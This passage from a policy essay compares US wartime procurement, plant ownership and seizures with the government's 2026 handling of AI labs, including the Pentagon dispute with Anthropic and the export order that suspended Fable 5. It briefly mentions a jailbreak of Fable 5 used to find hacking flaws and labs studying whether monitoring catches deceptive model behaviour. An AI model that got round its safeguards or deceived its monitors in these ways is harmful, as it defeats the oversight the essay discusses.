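In dissent, Judge Henderson thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request.

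Both sides have a serious argument. No army wants a supplier that can change its mind about a weapon in the middle of an operation, and the government's lawyer told the court that there was a real prospect of "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). That was the normal position under OSRD, where the government negotiated a new patent clause after companies refused the first one.

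The Pentagon has reduced its dependence on any one lab. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

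The public still knows little about what the labs have agreed to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing. One document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was in an earlier draft but not in the final contract.

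### Access, safety research and model weights

Access for testing is probably the easiest thing to secure by contract. A lab could give government testers early access to a new system and get detailed results back, on the model of the penicillin trials. The four Pentagon agreements already provide for information to flow both ways. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a lab that wanted to avoid testing could turn down the money.

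OSRD's loose performance clause suits safety research. A lab could agree to study whether its monitoring catches deceptive behaviour and to report by a certain date. An honest report that the monitoring doesn't work would fulfil the contract, which matters because companies have little commercial reason to publish bad news. The clause would not oblige the lab to fix the problem or delay a release. The government could demand either as a condition of further business, but a $200 million contract gives it limited leverage over a company that spends billions.

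Limits on how the government uses a model are also hard to enforce. Tillipman points out that a contractor's remedies usually arrive months or years after the disputed use. Many of these deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal contracting rules and have only the dispute procedures the parties write into them. Technical controls run by the lab could block a prohibited use as it happens, but Hegseth told the department in his January memo to use models free from such constraints.

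The hardest question is who has rights in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Suppose a lab trains a general model with its own money, and the government then pays it to adapt the model for finding flaws in military software. Under the long-form principle, the lab would own the adapted version, and the government could use it for defence without paying royalties. The lab would also keep the general model because it had already paid to develop it. Companies made the same argument in 1940 about knowledge they had already paid for. If the government supplied the computing power and much of the staff for the original training, the short form would be the better precedent.

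Patent terms alone are not enough, however, because patents are public and labs keep the weights of their best models secret. A licence is of little use unless the government also gets a copy of the weights or guaranteed access to the model. A copy would let the government run the model without the lab's permission, but it would soon be out of date. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point when it said that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". To keep up, the government would need the lab's continued cooperation or a contract that covered future versions.

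## Ownership and compulsion behind the contracts

Companies could hold out against OSRD's patent terms because OSRD had little leverage over them except money. Other parts of the wartime government could build a factory when no company would pay for it, and could force a company to take an order or give up its property. Nearly all companies stayed private, but the government owned the factories that made most of the weapons, so the common claim that the wartime state directed industry without owning it is only partly right.

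### Who owned the war plants

In *World War II offers lessons—and warnings—for the coronavirus fight* (Kahn, 2020), the historian Mark Wilson says that most of the wartime aircraft, tanks and ships came from new factories that the government paid for and companies ran under contract. Wilson disputes the idea that private enterprise won the production war by itself in his book *Destructive Creation*. The country spent roughly $25 billion on new manufacturing plant during the war, and about two-thirds of it was public money.

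Manufacturers had good reason not to build their own war plants, because a plant sized for a world war might stand idle once the war ended. In October 1940 Congress tried to encourage them with a tax break that let them write off defence plants over five years. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, whom Gropman quotes, thought a capitalist country had to "let business make money out of the process or business won't work". Many firms still would not take the risk, so the government took it on.

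The federal government owned many of the plants that private companies ran during the war, mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, had set it up in August 1940. When one of the armed services wanted more capacity, the Defense Plant Corporation paid for the building and machinery and kept the title. The company that would run the plant usually supervised its construction and then leased it, often for a token rent if all the output went to the government. Many leases also gave the company an option to buy the plant after the war. The Army and Navy owned other plants directly, including most of those that made explosives and filled shells, and paid companies a fee to operate them.

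The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $7 billion on some 2,300 projects. By 1945 it owned more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber and magnesium, about 70 per cent of the capacity for aircraft and aircraft engines, and more than half of the capacity for aluminium. The standard history of the corporation is Gerald White's *Billions for Defense* (1980).

Companies still profited under public ownership. Gropman cites an estimate that after-tax industrial profits rose 120 per cent during the war. The government took some of the money back. Kahn reports that most military contracts let it reclaim excess profits, and that taxes on such profits reached 90 per cent.

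In October 1944, Congress passed a law on selling surplus property. Companies that had run the government's plants bought many of them, often cheaply. US Steel paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost the government about $200 million. But the government could also use the sales to change an industry. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war, so officials steered the public aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser to give it competitors. The government kept the synthetic rubber plants until 1955.

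The Energy Department still uses this arrangement, with contractors running sixteen of the seventeen national laboratories that the Genesis Mission draws on. The government could do the same with a data centre, owning the building and chips while an AI lab trained models there. It would then physically control the compute, though it would still depend on the lab's researchers. The lease could include inspection and security rules that a lab might refuse in its own buildings.

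The wartime reason for public ownership mostly does not apply to AI, though. The Defense Plant Corporation existed because private investors would not pay for the factories, whereas investors have been eager to pay for data centres. A case for public ownership of data centres has to rest on other grounds, such as security or a fairer division of the profits.

### Forced orders and requisitions

The military draft law of September 1940 let the government place compulsory orders with companies. If a company refused one, the president could take over its plant, and the managers responsible risked up to three years in prison. A law of October 1941 let the government requisition machinery and materials for "fair and just" compensation. An owner who rejected the price received half of it at once and could sue for more. The WPB gained the use of these powers in January 1942.

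The government's powers of compulsion worked mainly by reducing what a company could gain by refusing a contract. Suppose a manufacturer disliked a contract that paid its costs plus 5 per cent. If it held out, it could expect a compulsory order for the same goods at a price set by officials, along with legal bills and newspaper stories about its lack of patriotism. The voluntary contract was nearly always better. This worked only if companies believed the government would use its powers and knew roughly what would happen if it did, so it made sense for officials to talk about those powers openly.

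Several dozen times between 1941 and 1945, the government went further and took over whole businesses, including coal mines, railways and factories. Most seizures followed a strike or an employer's refusal to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled labour disputes. A few were responses to poor performance, as in April 1942, when the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, a badly run aircraft maker, and put in new management. Owners kept their title throughout, and the government usually gave the business back once the dispute was over.

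Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company, resisted hardest, and the government took most of two years to deal with it. In 1944 its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused the board's order to extend a union contract. Roosevelt had the Commerce Department seize the company's Chicago operations, and on 27 April two soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the business within two weeks, after the union won an election there. Avery kept defying the board, and in December the Army seized Ward properties in several cities. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the seizure law covered war producers but not shops. An appeals court disagreed, but the Army left before the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

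The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes but rejected the idea in 1947. The usual test now comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided.

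A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would therefore need a statute. The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, a category that does not fit a general-purpose model well, because the public also uses it.

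### The June order against Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls rather than trying to seize a lab. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for government review before release. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

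Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, even an employee, could have access. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

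The administration feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it, and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

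The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation this letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, whereas the order covered foreigners everywhere. The letter also cited a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act.

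The essay's main objection is about what counts as an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. The department's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on huge numbers of the other model's answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

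A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. A week later the department withdrew its controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to new models for testing and assign research teams to the government's concerns. So the government got much of what a testing contract might have provided, without paying for it and without a court ruling on whether it had the power to impose the controls.

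### From one order to a system of permission

On 26 June, without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Later that month CNBC reported that a programme called Gold Eagle would let the White House decide which outside companies got early access to new models. A White House official denied it, saying that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Quartz (2026) carried both accounts. In August the main AI companies agreed to a voluntary review framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of "trusted partners" who would see new models first.

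On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal AI policy. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had moved classified work off Claude, is to build a system for labs to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened the same month to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that did not cooperate.

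| Federal action in 2026 | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations, on a disputed reading | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| July decisions on who could use new models | No licensing statute; the White House calls cooperation voluntary | GPT-5.6 cleared on 8 July; review framework agreed in August and still unpublished in September |
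| October threat of more controls | Probably the same export law | A warning, not an order |
| Super Intelligence Force charter | Presidential announcement; a charter cannot add to the powers Congress has given agencies | 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027 |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It worries that a president could give early access to one political party and not the other, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

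### Controlling release instead of production

The WPB sought to increase war production. It stopped car production to free metal and factories for tanks, and the carmakers got war contracts in place of their lost sales. The June order, by contrast, took a finished product away from its users and gave Anthropic nothing to make instead. Anthropic could also keep developing its next model, apart from the problem of its foreign employees. Controlling release does little about the dangers of a model that a lab uses only internally.

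The wartime government also had to pay for what it took. A law of October 1940 covered a situation rather like the one in June. If the government refused to let arms or machinery be exported, it could requisition them, but it had to compensate the owner. That October it took over aircraft built for Sweden. Export controls on a model cost the government almost nothing, so it has less reason to think hard before using them.

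Secrecy also changes how companies respond. The order to stop car production was public and applied to the whole industry. A lab that knows the government can shut off its best model in 90 minutes, but does not know what standard it must meet, will probably concede more than the law requires. This makes the threat more powerful than the WPB's and much easier to abuse.

Limits on release have a drawback that the wartime stop orders did not, because foreign labs can release competing models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one test. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

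### Soft nationalization, two years on

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted much of this. They expected Washington to add one form of control after another as its security worries grew, until regulation was hard to distinguish from nationalization, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They thought a single government project that absorbed the labs was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons.

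The events of 2026 fit that forecast well. The Pentagon's supply chain label, the export order and the vetted lists of early users all increased the state's influence over the labs without transferring any shares. The forecast fits less well if it means that this influence would grow steadily, because the administration dropped its strictest control after 18 days and the body it created in October began without any new rules. The government has shown that it can interrupt a release, which takes far less control than running a lab.

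### What it would cost to take a lab over

Ackerman wants to expropriate the AI companies outright. The best argument for public ownership is that it would let a government direct the research itself. As the owner, the government could cancel a dangerous training run, or keep a model off the market at a loss, without having to justify the decision under export law. The profits would also go to the public.

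Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed this kind of control. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that centralised control of computing would be dangerous in itself, and preferred existing law and flexible standards. The secrecy of 2026 makes his argument stronger than it was in 2023, because a government that owned the leading lab would be judging the safety of its own product, with fewer outsiders able to contradict it. But flexible standards depend on companies keeping their promises when a competitor is about to overtake them, and Thierer's approach offers no strong solution to that problem.

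The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, close to what the United States spends on defence in a year. If a lab went bankrupt, its owners' shares might be worth little, and the government could buy the assets far more cheaply.

A temporary seizure would cost less, but it would still be expensive. During the war the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that a fair rent for the building and machines was not enough, because the owner had also lost its customers. Most of an AI lab's value is also intangible. If a court set the compensation at 10 per cent of Anthropic's value a year, six months would cost about $48 billion. The government would get the weights and the computing contracts, but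 it could not stop the researchers from resigning.

### Equity stakes without an exit

Washington has recently preferred to buy stakes in companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The next month the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel in grants. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

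In wartime, the Defense Plant Corporation owned particular factories and could decide who ran them, but it had no share in the companies. The government's tenth of Intel instead gives it a share in the whole company and very little say over any one factory. If it held a similar stake in an AI lab, it would have an incentive that a regulator should not have, because an order like the one in June would reduce the value of its own shares, while the same order against a competitor might raise it.

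The wartime government also planned how it would give up ownership. Leases often named the likely buyer, and Congress wrote rules for the sales before the fighting stopped. The Intel agreement set no date or condition for selling the government's shares. Delay might do little harm with shares, which can hold their value for decades. It would matter much more if the government bought data centres, because their chips could be obsolete within a few years, before Congress agreed on how to sell the centres.
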